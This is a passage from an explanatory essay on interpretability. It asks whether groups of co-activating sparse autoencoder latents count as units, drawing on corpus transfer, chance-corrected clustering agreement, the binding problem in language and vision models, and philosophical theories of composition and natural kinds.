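To find the cause, the researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with sparse coding, an older method that runs a new search for the best few directions for each input. When they gave sparse coding the true directions, a classifier using its output was about 97 per cent accurate on the withheld combinations, with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 concepts. When they gave it the directions an SAE had learned, it did little better than the SAE's own encoder, which means the main fault was in the learned directions.

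These results seem to conflict with the neat unions that Bolik and colleagues found in artificial data, probably because the training data differed. The features in the artificial data were active independently, so any two sometimes occurred together and sometimes apart. If this explains the conflict, the combinations in the training data affect whether latents keep their roles in new combinations, and a group of latents may partly reflect which concepts happened to occur together in that data.

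It is not yet clear how far this applies to language models. On eight text-classification tasks using activations from Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding with a learned dictionary beat a TopK SAE every time, by 1.2 percentage points on average. But those tasks did not withhold any combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark does so for natural-language concepts, so their evidence of failure on new combinations comes from artificial data.

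### From one corpus to another

The choice of text can affect groups both when researchers train the SAE and when they count co-activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the activations. If every mention of smoke in the training text came with a siren, an SAE could assign one latent to both. Later counting that latent's activations in stories about garden bonfires would not reveal that it combined two features.

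At the counting stage, the latents stay the same but their company changes. Suppose one latent fires on quotation marks and another on verbs of speech such as "said", and a researcher counts both in 10,000 blocks of news and 10,000 blocks of computer code:

| Corpus | Quotation marks | Verbs of speech | Both | Expected by chance | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 600 | 500 | 400 | 30 | 0.57 |
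| Code | 5,000 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 0.002 |

In news, a latent for quotation marks and a latent for speech would almost certainly be in one group. In code, where quotation marks enclose text for the program to use, the two are no longer correlated. If the speech latent never fired in code, the code would provide no evidence about the pair. When reporting results, a researcher should distinguish between a group whose members are active but no longer correlated and one whose members are inactive.

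Evidence on how well latents transfer between domains is mixed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite evaluations in which SAEs trained on general text often failed to find concepts that carried over to other domains, but also work in medicine and pathology where latents transferred better.

A held-out test can measure how much a set of groups depends on its corpus. The researcher fits groups on news, fits them again on code with the same SAE and settings, and compares how the two runs divide the latents. Paulo and Belrose showed that even a new random seed can replace most of the latents, so the SAE must stay the same. Only latents that fire often enough in both corpora should count.

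The researcher also needs to know how well two partitions agree when the kind of text stays the same, which can be measured by splitting the news at random and comparing the partitions from the two halves. If these agree at only 0.6, a score of 0.5 between news and code is weak evidence that the change of corpus altered the groups. Geneticists use a similar check for groups of genes. *Representation Methods of Transcriptomics with Applications in Neuroimmune Biology* describes testing them on either an independent dataset or a random subsample of the original.

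### Correcting agreement for chance

The Rand index compares two partitions by the share of all pairs of latents that are either in the same group in both partitions or in different groups in both. Suppose the groups are {A, B, C} and {D, E, F} on news text, and {A, B} and {C, D, E, F} on code. Six latents form 15 pairs. Of these, 4 are together in both partitions and 6 are apart in both, so the index is 10/15, or about 0.67.

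Even unrelated partitions can have a high Rand index, because the index counts a pair as agreement when both partitions put its members in different groups. With many small groups, this is true of almost every pair. If 1,000 latents fall into 200 groups of five, two random partitions will have an average Rand index of about 0.992.

The adjusted Rand index removes the agreement expected by chance. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, write it as

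$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - E[\text{RI}]}{1 - E[\text{RI}]}$$

where $\text{RI}$ is the Rand index and $E[\text{RI}]$ is its average over random partitions. Identical partitions score 1, chance agreement scores 0, and partitions that agree less than chance score below 0.

The usual way to calculate the average is to shuffle the latents among the groups while keeping the number and sizes of the groups fixed. In the example, 6 of the 15 pairs share a group in news and 7 share one in code. The expected agreement is therefore (6/15 × 7/15) + (9/15 × 8/15), or 0.51, and the adjusted score is (0.67 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.32. The two partitions agree more than expected by chance, but chance accounts for much of the 0.67.

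The adjusted score depends on the random model used to calculate the expected agreement. Gates and Ahn show that changing this model can change which partitions look most alike. If every partition of the six latents is equally likely, whatever the number and sizes of its groups, the expected agreement rises to 0.62 and the adjusted score falls to 0.13. Shuffling keeps group sizes fixed, but a method such as connected components can produce quite different sizes in each corpus. *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) lists two drawbacks of the correction: it depends on a random model, and it makes the score harder to interpret.

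*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) recommends the adjusted Rand index when the reference partition has large groups of equal size, and adjusted mutual information (AMI) when its groups are unequal and some are small. Groups of latents are often unequal, so AMI will usually suit them better. Mutual information measures how much a latent's group in one partition reveals about its group in the other. In the form that Bolik and colleagues use, AMI is

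$$\text{AMI}(U,V) = \frac{I(U;V) - E[I(U;V)]}{\max(H(U),\,H(V)) - E[I(U;V)]}$$

where $U$ and $V$ are the partitions, $I$ is their mutual information, $E$ is its average after shuffling, and $H$ is a partition's entropy, which is higher when it has many groups of similar size. As before, 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance.

Bolik and colleagues grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by the overlap between their signatures, then used this score to compare the groups with human categories such as birds. With the main SAE for the smallest Gemma model, AMI peaked at 0.42, while grouping by the similarity of the original activation vectors reached 0.47. Some SAEs for larger Gemma models did slightly better than the original vectors, but overall the signatures had no advantage. Words that people put in one category therefore do not reliably share latents.

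Latents without a group, like many in Gagvani and colleagues' driving network, need careful handling whichever score a researcher uses. If the researcher puts them all in one "ungrouped" category, every pair of latents that is ungrouped in both corpora counts as agreement, even though the category is not a real group.

### Following one group into new data

A low score can also reflect the grouping algorithm. In *Is My Network Module Preserved and Reproducible?*, Langfelder, Luo and colleagues (2011) faced this problem with modules, groups of genes that tend to be active together. They distinguish weak non-preservation, where the current settings fail to find a module in new data, from strong non-preservation, where no settings would find it. Comparing the groups found in each dataset can establish weak non-preservation, but rarely strong. For example, a slightly higher grouping threshold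 might break up a group of features on code inputs even if its members remain well connected.

They instead take the group's members from the reference data, without refitting, and measure in the new data whether the members are still strongly linked (density) and whether the links that were strong or weak in the reference data still are (connectivity). The connectivity measures also capture some of the information about relative strengths that a list of members leaves out.

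Langfelder and colleagues shuffle the group labels in the new data many times and calculate how many standard deviations the real value lies above the shuffled average. They combine several such scores into one. *Acceleration of Age-Associated Methylation Patterns in HIV-1-Infected Adults*, which applies the method to chemical marks on DNA, gives the usual thresholds. A combined score above 10 means strong preservation, 2 to 10 means weak to moderate preservation, and below 2 means none. Large groups score higher because a pattern among hundreds of members is less likely to arise by chance. A module of 600 latents, like Kendiukhov's, could therefore outscore a group of five whose links had survived equally well. Langfelder and colleagues recommend comparing ranks when groups differ in size.

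An example from gene research shows why a group that dissolves in a new context may still have been a unit in the old one. Researchers mapped how the activity of 24 genes involved in making cholesterol varied together in the livers of female mice. The pattern was very similar in male livers, much weaker in fat, and not visible in muscle or brain. These genes share a known biological job, so the pattern's absence from muscle does not mean the group in the liver is an accident. A network could likewise use a group of latents as a unit when processing news but not code.

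A group can also keep its members in a new corpus because that corpus shares the pattern that may have produced the group. Latents for smoke and sirens, for example, would probably stay linked in news, novels and police reports, because all three describe fires in cities. A second corpus is most informative when it lacks that pattern, so a gardening manual would test this pair better than another newspaper.

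## Does joint activation show which features belong to the same object?

In the earlier example of a red square beside a blue circle, the list of active latents (red, square, blue and circle) would also fit a blue square beside a red circle. The binding problem is cognitive scientists' term for working out which properties go together. Finding that a group of latents has the same members in every corpus doesn't solve this problem, because it concerns which properties the network attributes to each object in a single input.

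If the number of objects is unknown and each combination appears at most once, the list fits seven possible pictures: two with two objects, four with three and one with all four. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, calculated that knowing a picture contains all of seven colours and all of seven shapes still leaves 47.7 bits of uncertainty, as much as a choice among more than 200 trillion equally likely pictures.

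Counting joint activations over many pictures doesn't show which features belong to the same object in any one picture, whether a researcher counts by picture or by object. Suppose that half of 1,000 pictures show a red square and a blue circle, and the other half show a blue square and a red circle. The latents for red, blue, square and circle are all active on every picture, so every pair has a Jaccard similarity of 1. If the researcher counts by object instead, red and square occur together on 500 of the 2,000 objects, exactly as often as chance predicts.

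### Where the problem comes from

In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) argued that conventional theories of the brain had no way to express relations between active cells, such as that they represent parts of the same object. When several objects are present at once, their active cells merge into one undivided set, a problem he called the "superposition catastrophe".

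The superposition catastrophe is different from the superposition of features, which arises from a shortage of dimensions. A network with enough dimensions could give red, blue, square and circle a neuron each, with no interference between them. The catastrophe would still occur, because the same four neurons would be active for a red square and a blue circle as for a blue square and a red circle.

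According to the Psychonomic Society's *AP&P Digital Event*, the psychologist Anne Treisman's papers of the 1980s and 1990s were perhaps the first to state the binding problem explicitly. In her theory, the visual system registers colours and shapes separately, and focused attention joins those in the same place. When this failed in her experiments, people reported illusory conjunctions, such as a blue A when the display contained an A and something blue but no blue A. A psychology textbook from Macmillan notes that they made this mistake more often than they reported a letter or colour that was absent, so they were wrongly pairing properties they had detected, not just guessing.

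Artificial systems make similar mistakes. Huang and colleagues report a test in which models that take both images and text had to describe one square of a grid of patterns. One model described a triangle with an X inside it, combining elements from two neighbouring squares. Such errors became much rarer when the experimenters cut the grid into separate images.

### What each solution would mean for grouping

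One solution is to have a feature for every combination of properties, such as "red square". The active set then shows which properties go together, but the number of features grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes require 20 features if the network represents them separately and 100 if it represents every combination. For $k$ properties with $m$ values each, the totals are $km$ and $m^k$. Four properties with ten values each would therefore require 40 separate features or 10,000 combined ones, and 10,000 is more than half the size of a 16,000-latent dictionary.

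If colour, shape and size have ten values each, representing every pair of values takes 300 features, compared with 1,000 for every combination of all three. But pair features can still fail to show which properties belong to the same object. A small red square, a large blue square and a large red circle together activate "red square", "large square" and "large and red", although the picture contains no large red square.

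If a network uses combined features such as "red square" and "blue circle", latents that fire together may well represent different objects, since both are active when a picture shows both shapes. Finding a combined latent is weak evidence that the network has such a feature, because a sparse autoencoder's sparsity penalty favours combined latents even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

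A network can also distinguish objects by location. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, so the features for red and square may be active on one patch while those for blue and circle are active on another. Co-activation on the same token is then much better evidence that two features belong to the same object than co-activation somewhere in the same image.

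Location is still an imperfect guide to which features belong to the same object. One object usually covers many patches, a patch on a boundary can show two objects, and attention copies information between tokens. In text, "red" and "square" are separate tokens, so features for both properties are active on "square" only if attention copies the colour information there. Bolik and colleagues found that adding an adjective can also stop some of the noun's latents from firing. The latents active on the noun are therefore not simply a list of the object's properties.

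Von der Malsburg's own solution was that cells representing the same object fire in synchrony on a fine time scale, and that these correlations control which connections between cells conduct signals. Synchrony is a form of co-activation, so a researcher who recorded activity finely enough could use it to group cells by object. A transformer has no such timing, because each latent has only one activation per token at a given layer.

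Some models separate objects over time more crudely, by dealing with them one after another. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, studied models that refer to each object by writing out its coordinates. Fine-tuning models to do this on new tasks eliminated their binding errors.

The last solution is a shared tag, much as a cloakroom gives a coat and its owner the same number. Let $r$, $s$, $b$ and $c$ be the vectors for red, square, blue and circle, and let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be two tags. For a red square and a blue circle, the network could store $r+t_1$ and $s+t_1$ on two tokens, and $b+t_2$ and $c+t_2$ on two others. Adding tags in this way works only while the properties remain on separate tokens. If the network adds everything into one vector, the two pictures become identical:

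$$(r+t_1)+(s+t_1)+(b+t_2)+(c+t_2) = (r+t_1)+(c+t_1)+(b+t_2)+(s+t_2)$$

A single vector for the whole picture therefore has to combine colour and shape by some operation other than addition. It could store the products of colour and shape coordinates, for example, but ten coordinates for each property would give 100 products, as many as if every combination had its own feature.

### Tags in language models

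Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of additive tags, which they call binding IDs. They gave LLaMA 30B, a language model from Meta, short texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city each person lives in. They hypothesized that the model adds one tag to the activations for Alice and France and another to those for Bob and Thailand, then answers by matching tags.

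To test this, they averaged activations over 500 samples and subtracted the average for the first country from the average for the second. The names of countries cancel out, leaving an estimate of the difference between the tags. They did the same for people. By adding this difference at one token and subtracting it at the other, they could swap the tags without replacing the names. The table shows how often the model's answers still matched the original text:

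| Change to the activations | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Make the same changes with random vectors | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and swapping both sets restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so these results are strong evidence that the model uses the tags.

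The tags also worked across tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for the task's own tags and about 30 per cent with no tags or random ones. Accuracy fell when tags were too similar. Feng and Steinhardt found the tagging mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but they found a different mechanism in one question-answering task.

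Their texts contained only two or three pairs, and later work shows that longer lists are harder. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with up to 72 billion parameters. In one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the model has to say what Tim loves. It could find the answer by position (the fourth pair), by name (the pair containing Tim) or through a pointer directly to "tea".

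To distinguish these mechanisms, the researchers copied activations from the end of another prompt, in which the question is about Ann, who is in the second pair and loves pie. The answer to the original question should change to "jam" if the copied activations carry a position, to "ale" if they carry Ann's name, and to "pie" if they carry a pointer to the answer.

All three mechanisms contributed. With 20 groups of words, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the indicated position, much as the image model combined patterns from neighbouring squares. A formula combining all three mechanisms predicted Gemma 2 2B's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating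 every answer as equally likely.

*Mixing Mechanisms* therefore suggests that co-activation can show which features belong together only in some cases. Retrieval by name depends on the token for "tea" also carrying information about Tim, so latents for both could fire on that token. Retrieval by position does not require the token to carry information about Tim.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) supports the idea that tags depend on the order in which a text mentions things. It describes how a model's activations change when the question switches from one stated fact to another. With new names, the change pointed in nearly the same direction (average cosines of 0.88 to 0.93 in three models). Reversing the order of the facts nearly reversed the direction (cosines of −0.82 to −0.93).

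This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's earlier finding that moving the stored activations to different positions barely changed the answers. The order of mention can determine a tag when the model first reads the text, and the tag can then stay with the activations when they are moved. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also finds separate subspaces for order and word identity in the vectors that attention compares.

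Vision-language models appear to tag objects by location. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) identified spatial indices that do not depend on what the objects are, and traced binding errors to failures of these indices.

### Do vision transformers know which patches belong together?

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. If $x$ and $y$ are the patches' activation vectors, the best probe estimated the probability as

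$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, $b$ is an offset and $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability. The probe multiplies coordinates of one patch by coordinates of the other, so it can compare them. A linear probe, which only adds a score for each patch, did much worse.

Always answering "different objects" would give an accuracy of 72.6 per cent. The probe reached 90.2 per cent on DINOv2-Large, a model trained to represent different views of an image consistently, and 82.9 per cent on CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. It reached only 76.3 per cent on MAE, which learns to fill in missing patches. The ability to tell whether features belong to the same object therefore seems to depend on training and not just on the transformer design.

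In a picture of three red cars and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished the individual cars, even though two were identical. Later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. So a researcher could find latents for separate objects in one layer and for their shared category in another.

The researchers also took the part of each patch's activation vector that the probe uses and shuffled it among the patches of an image. A retrained classifier then outlined individual objects less accurately, with its score falling from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. Giving patches of the same object a shared average signal raised the score to 37.0 per cent. These changes suggest that the signal is useful, but the researchers caution that they have not shown that binding causally affects performance. Their method also assumes that the probe cleanly separates binding from a patch's other properties.

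High accuracy can also come from easy cases. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, points out that two patches of one object are usually close together. His probes correctly linked 97.5 per cent of same-object pairs in the smallest objects but only 61.6 per cent in the largest. Even among the largest objects, the estimated probability in DINOv3 that two patches belonged to the same object fell from 0.74 for pairs less than three patches apart to 0.50 for the most distant pairs.

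The probes were also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. Similarity between the patches' vectors accounted for only about half of this gap. The apparent signal for a particular object may therefore partly reflect nearness and shared category. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) cites a related finding by Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) that attention heads that track continuity in artificial images contribute to binding.

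### How much does a list of properties leave out?

Evidence that a network links patches does not directly show that it links colours to shapes. Huang and colleagues tested whether networks link colours to shapes, using artificial pictures of 18 objects drawn from six colours and six shapes. They defined binding information as $I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$, where $I(O;Z)$ is the mutual information between the objects present, $O$, and the model's representation, $Z$. They subtracted $I(F;Z)$, the information about which properties, $F$, are present, to exclude what the colours and shapes alone reveal.

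In the test pictures, specifying the objects took 39.9 bits, of which the list of colours and shapes supplied only 7.0. A perfect set of latents for individual colours and shapes would thus provide less than a fifth of the information if researchers recorded only which ones were active. The other 32.9 bits concern which colours go with which shapes. The researchers trained probes on DINOv2-Large to see how much of this information its representations contain:

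| Representation | Type of probe | Share of all 39.9 bits | Share of the 32.9 bits about pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token for the whole image | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token for the whole image | Products of coordinates | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token for the whole image | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | Attention, then products | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The model appears to keep most of the pairing information across its patches but lose much of it in the summary token. Most of what remains there is available through products of coordinates, as expected if simple addition cannot preserve the pairing.

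A single SAE latent would probably also be poor at detecting "red square" from the summary token of such a crowded picture, because the encoder, like the linear probe, computes a weighted sum for each latent before applying a cut-off. A combination of latents might do better, but only if researchers recorded how strongly each one activated, because recording only whether it was active discards information that the products may need.

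A network may not use the pairing even when a probe can recover it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear probes can recover an object's attribute from CLIP's image or text embeddings. But when CLIP compares images with captions, it behaves as if each were an unordered list of concepts. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) therefore distinguishes binding that works through the model's own comparisons from binding that requires a trained probe.

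### From an active set to a represented object

A group of co-active latents can stand for a represented object when the input contains no other object that the properties could belong to. If a picture contains only a red square, the latents for red and square are enough to describe it. The same is true if the latents fire on one token and the researcher has checked that the token carries information about only one object.

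With several objects, researchers have to add an assignment that links each active property to an object. They could write the two pictures from the start of the section as:

$$\{(\text{red},1),\ (\text{square},1),\ (\text{blue},2),\ (\text{circle},2)\}$$

$$\{(\text{red},1),\ (\text{circle},1),\ (\text{blue},2),\ (\text{square},2)\}$$

The numbers could come from tokens, locations or tags. If they come from tags, researchers have to record which tag accompanies which property. Adding latents for the tags to the active set is not enough, because both pictures would still produce the same set, {red, blue, square, circle, tag 1, tag 2}.

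The assignment must also allow one latent to belong to several objects. In a picture of a red square and a red circle, the latent for red belongs to both. Leiden and most of the other grouping methods place each latent in only one group, so they could not describe this picture correctly even with perfect latents. Two identical red squares also need separate entries, and only something like location can distinguish them.

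Researchers can test a proposed group by swapping the colours of two objects, so that the picture still contains the same colours and shapes. If the group's activations do not change, they cannot represent which colour belongs to which shape. If they do change, the next step is to intervene as Feng and Steinhardt did, by swapping the proposed tags and checking whether the model's answers change to match.

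Passing both tests would show that the network represented red and square as belonging to the same object in that input. It would not make their latents a unit, because another picture may contain a red circle. The tags in language models are more plausible units. They lie in a shared subspace, transfer between several tasks and affect the model's answers predictably, whichever people and places they connect.

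## What do philosophers require before many things count as one?

The latents for red and square can describe one object in a picture without being one thing in the network. Philosophers have long asked what makes many things one, but they have not agreed on a single standard, and they have mostly considered bricks, organisms, species and brains. Some require a relation that joins the parts. Others require a cause that keeps the parts together, a pattern of strong interactions, a shared role in a process, or something that responds to the parts jointly.

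### When do things compose something?

Van Inwagen (1987), in *When Are Objects Parts?*, asks the most general version of the question. Some things compose an object if no two of them overlap, they are all parts of the object, and every part of the object shares a part with at least one of them. The bricks of a brick house compose it, and so do its north and south halves. His "special composition question" is what someone would have to do to separate things to make them compose something. The answer can't use words like "part" or "whole", because that would assume what it is meant to explain. It also tells us only when composition happens, not what composition is, just as someone can know that every number except 0 has a reciprocal without knowing what a reciprocal is.

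Restricted answers hold that some things compose an object and others don't, depending on how they are related. Van Inwagen tests four relations, each tighter than the one before, on pairs of people:

- *Contact*: two people shake hands.
- *Fastening*: their fingers become paralysed, so nobody can separate them without injuring them.
- *Cohesion*: instant glue bonds their skin.
- *Fusion*: a surgeon joins identical twins at the wrist so neatly that no boundary remains.

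In each case, van Inwagen argues, there are still only two people, and no new object has them both as parts. He admits that he can't prove this, because he knows of nothing more obvious to derive it from. An opponent could reply that people are a special case, since ten thousand loose blocks do seem to compose something once a builder stacks them into a model cathedral. Van Inwagen accepts that some things may begin to compose an object when they touch, but denies that touching can be the whole explanation.

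He gave his own restricted answer in a later book: things compose something if and only if their activity "constitutes a life" (quoted in Skowronski, *Cryptobiosis and Composition*). Atoms can therefore compose a cat but not a table. Cryptobiosis, a state in which an organism's metabolism stops and later restarts, poses a problem for this answer. If nothing the atoms do during the pause constitutes a life, the organism seems to stop existing and then start again. A defender could say that the life is suspended rather than ended.

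Latents are not material objects, so none of these answers applies to them directly. But the four cases show that a tighter relation is not necessarily the right one. Raising the minimum Jaccard similarity from 0.4 to 0.9 is like replacing the handshake with glue. Anyone who claims that co-activation above some level makes latents a unit should test the claim on latents that always fire together but still seem separate, as smoke and siren latents would in a collection of reports about city fires.

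### If everything composes something, or nothing does

Universalists hold that any separate things, wherever they are, compose an object. *The Moon and Sixpence* defends this view, which implies that the moon and a coin on a desk are parts of a single object.

David Lewis based an argument for universalism on the difficulty of drawing a line between a whole and a mere collection. If a builder takes a house apart brick by brick, no single brick seems to make the difference. Anyone who gives a restricted answer must either accept a sharp cut-off or allow that it can be vague whether an object exists, and Lewis thought existence could not be vague. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Composition* also discusses sharp cut-offs under restricted answers.

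Van Inwagen objects that universalism is wrong about living things. Suppose none of the atoms that composed him ten years ago are in his body now. He argues that if atoms compose something however they are arranged, they must compose the same thing for as long as they all exist. Since they once composed him, they should still compose him. But they now form something like a thin shell around the Earth, about 8,000 miles across, and he is not that shell.

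He says openly that his argument assumes an object is wholly present at each moment. A universalist can reply that objects extend through time as well as space. On this view, the organism is a sum of temporary stages of atoms, including only the stages when each atom was in the body.

Universalism makes it trivially true that a group of latents is one thing. Ten latents form 1,013 sets with two or more members, and each set composes something. The latents for "some of" and "all of" compose something, and so do any latents for Tuesday, Korean text and opening brackets, but only the first set helps a researcher place a phrase on a scale. A universalist can accept this, because the view doesn't imply that all wholes are equally useful. The remaining question is which wholes help people predict, explain or change what the network does.

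Nihilists hold that two or more things never compose anything, so the only material objects are simples, which have no parts. Van Inwagen replies that he exists and is not a simple. Many nihilists say that talk of a table can still be useful when simples are "arranged tablewise". Noonan's *The Challenge to Nihilism* discusses the objection that nihilists must then answer a question much like the one they put to their opponents, such as when simples are arranged tablewise.

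A nihilist about groups of latents denies that the "some of" and "all of" latents form one thing, but still needs to know when one label or one intervention will do for both. Universalists disagree with nihilists about what exists, but researchers face this practical problem on either view.

### Clusters with a mechanism behind them

Philosophers of science ask, more narrowly, why some properties occur together reliably enough to support predictions. Someone who learns that an animal is a tiger can infer a lot more about it. Samples of water resemble one another because they share a molecular structure, but no single property seems to explain the resemblance among members of a species.

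Richard Boyd's answer was the homeostatic property cluster. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, quotes him as defining such a kind by a set of properties that often occur together and the "homeostatic" mechanisms that cause them to do so. A member can lack some of the properties. For a species, the mechanisms include interbreeding, shared selection pressures and limits on how organisms develop. Many philosophers treat this as a theory of all natural kinds, but Magnus, in *NK≠HPC*, argues that the popular version differs from Boyd's own.

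Slater borrows an example from Christopher Peacocke that shows why a mechanism might matter. A roulette ball lands on red 100 times in a row. Someone who has watched the first 50 spins and knows that the wheel is fair has no good reason to expect red on the next, even though the pattern is real and will continue. According to Peacocke, a sound prediction requires some condition that explains the pattern.

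To apply Boyd's standard to latents, we can treat each token as an individual and each active latent as one of its properties. A researcher would then have to count co-activations and find what causes them. For smoke and siren latents, part of the cause lies outside the network, in burning buildings and fire engines. City fires are a reasonable kind of event and have a mechanism that produces both properties, so these latents could meet Boyd's conditions, but that would not make them a unit in the network.

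For the group to be a unit in the network, the mechanism would also have to be in the network. For example, one earlier component might write both signals into the residual stream. Researchers could disable that component, keep the text the same, and check whether the latents still fire together. They would also need to rule out the SAE as the cause, since interference and the SAE's sparsity penalty can create or hide co-activation.

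Slater doubts that a mechanism is enough. A thermostat is a homeostatic mechanism, but it won't keep a room warm if its wiring is unreliable. A second device could restart the thermostat whenever it failed, but that device might fail too. He also discusses a regress that Carl Craver raised. Liver cells in two people belong to one kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains them, but it is unclear what makes the two mechanisms the same kind. If a further mechanism does, the same question arises about that mechanism. Defenders can reply that the regress stops wherever the parts have a fixed structure, as molecules do. Slater accepts that this may work in some cases but doubts that it always will.

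He also doubts that a mechanism is necessary. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* look almost identical but do not interbreed, so interbreeding cannot keep the two species alike. They may be similar simply because they share an ancestor and little has happened since to make them differ.

### Stable clusters without the mechanism

Slater therefore drops the mechanism and keeps the stability it was supposed to provide. He calls the relevant property "cliquish stability" and illustrates it with five friends. If Peg, Quinn and Ralph are at the shopping centre, Sarah and Tim are probably there as well. If $[\varphi]$ is the whole cluster and $[\varphi_1], [\varphi_2], \dots$ are many of its smaller subsets, the cluster is cliquishly stable when, for every individual $x$,

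$$\blacksquare\big(([\varphi_1]x \Rightarrow [\varphi]x) \wedge ([\varphi_2]x \Rightarrow [\varphi]x) \wedge \dots\big)$$

The arrow means that having the subset makes it probable that $x$ has the cluster, in the loose sense of having many of its properties. The square means that these links are robust, so they would still hold in somewhat different circumstances. The required probability and robustness depend on the science that uses the category. A species that natural selection is slowly splitting in two may be stable enough for medicine but not for the study of evolution.

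High scores between pairs of latents do not establish cliquish stability. Suppose latents A and B fire together on 100 tokens, B and C on another 100, and A and C on another 100, and none of them fires on any other token. Each pair has a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, so a graph could link all three. But whenever two of them are active, the third is not. To apply Slater's test, researchers have to count how often larger combinations fire together and check whether several active members predict most of the others.

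The weekday group in GPT-2 Small fails this test because at most two of its eight latents fire on any token. If the "Friday" latent and the hub both fire, a researcher can infer that the other six are silent.

An obvious objection is that without a mechanism, nothing distinguishes a stable cluster from a lucky run at roulette. Slater replies that a fact can come about by luck and still be secure. If a clumsy archer won yesterday's tournament by a fluke, it will always be true that the archer won. Slater also cites Peter Lipton, who asked why stability with a hidden cause should be easier to know about than stability that is a brute fact.

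That is a fair reply about what makes a cluster useful, but researchers also need evidence that the cluster is stable. If they know the mechanism behind it, they can predict which changes it should survive. Otherwise, they have to test it on new kinds of text, including text that lacks whatever first made its features activate together.

A different objection concerns kinds whose members come in several forms. Peacocks have long trains and peahens do not, so the two kinds of plumage never occur on the same bird, although both are typical of the species. *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History* (2005) argues that the property-cluster approach cannot explain such stable differences because it focuses on similarities between individuals. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* responds by redefining co-occurrence in terms of information theory.

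An informational standard could count latents as one unit even if they never fire together, such as those that represent opposite sides of one axis, because the state of one reveals something about the other. But the standard would be hard to apply to sparse latents, because they would rarely fire together by chance anyway.

### Strong links inside, weak links outside

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The architecture of complexity*, calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts fall into blocks, with strong interactions within each block and weak but not negligible ones between blocks. He claims that each block behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run it depends on them only through some aggregate of their behaviour.

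His example is a well-insulated building whose rooms contain cubicles. Heat passes easily through the partitions between cubicles and slowly through the walls between rooms. A small invented version has cubicles A1 and A2 in one room and B1 and B2 in another. Each number shows how fast one cubicle's temperature moves towards another's, in degrees per hour for each degree of difference:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
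|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **A2** | 10 | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **B1** | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 10 |
| **B2** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | – |

Suppose the cubicles start at 30, 10, 12 and 8 degrees. After 15 minutes, the difference between A1 and A2 has fallen from 20 degrees to 0.13, while the average temperatures of the rooms have only changed from 20 and 10 degrees to about 19.5 and 10.5. From then on, one thermometer in each room is enough to predict what will happen. This gives a physical reason for treating each room as a unit.

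Which parts form a block depends on how strong a link must be to count as internal, but in some systems the exact cut-off hardly matters. Simon puts a typical covalent bond at 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole and a hydrogen bond at about 10, with ionic bonds generally in between. In matter without ionic bonds, any cut-off between 10 and 80 therefore gives the same molecules. Gagvani and colleagues found no such gap in the co-activation scores of their driving network, and the number of groups changed with the threshold.

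One objection is that many complex systems don't divide neatly into blocks. Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, notes that the idea of hierarchy was challenged when researchers began applying complexity theory to social systems. Simon points out that household consumption has strong links to most parts of an economy, and he adjusts his account to give it a special role. Dense latents might need the same treatment in neural networks. Simon replies more generally that nearly decomposable systems are very rare among all conceivable systems but common in nature. Whether they are common inside neural networks is an empirical question.

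Researchers can't use co-activation scores as the entries in Simon's matrix, because his entries are strengths of influence, and smoke and siren latents can have a high score without influencing each other. Latents from the same SAE on the same token don't act on one another directly, because the SAE computes them all from one activation vector. The entries would have to come from the latents' effects on later layers. For example, a researcher could ablate the latents singly and in pairs and enter each pair's interaction in the matrix. A group would be a block if its members interacted strongly with one another and weakly with everything else.

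### Parts of a working mechanism

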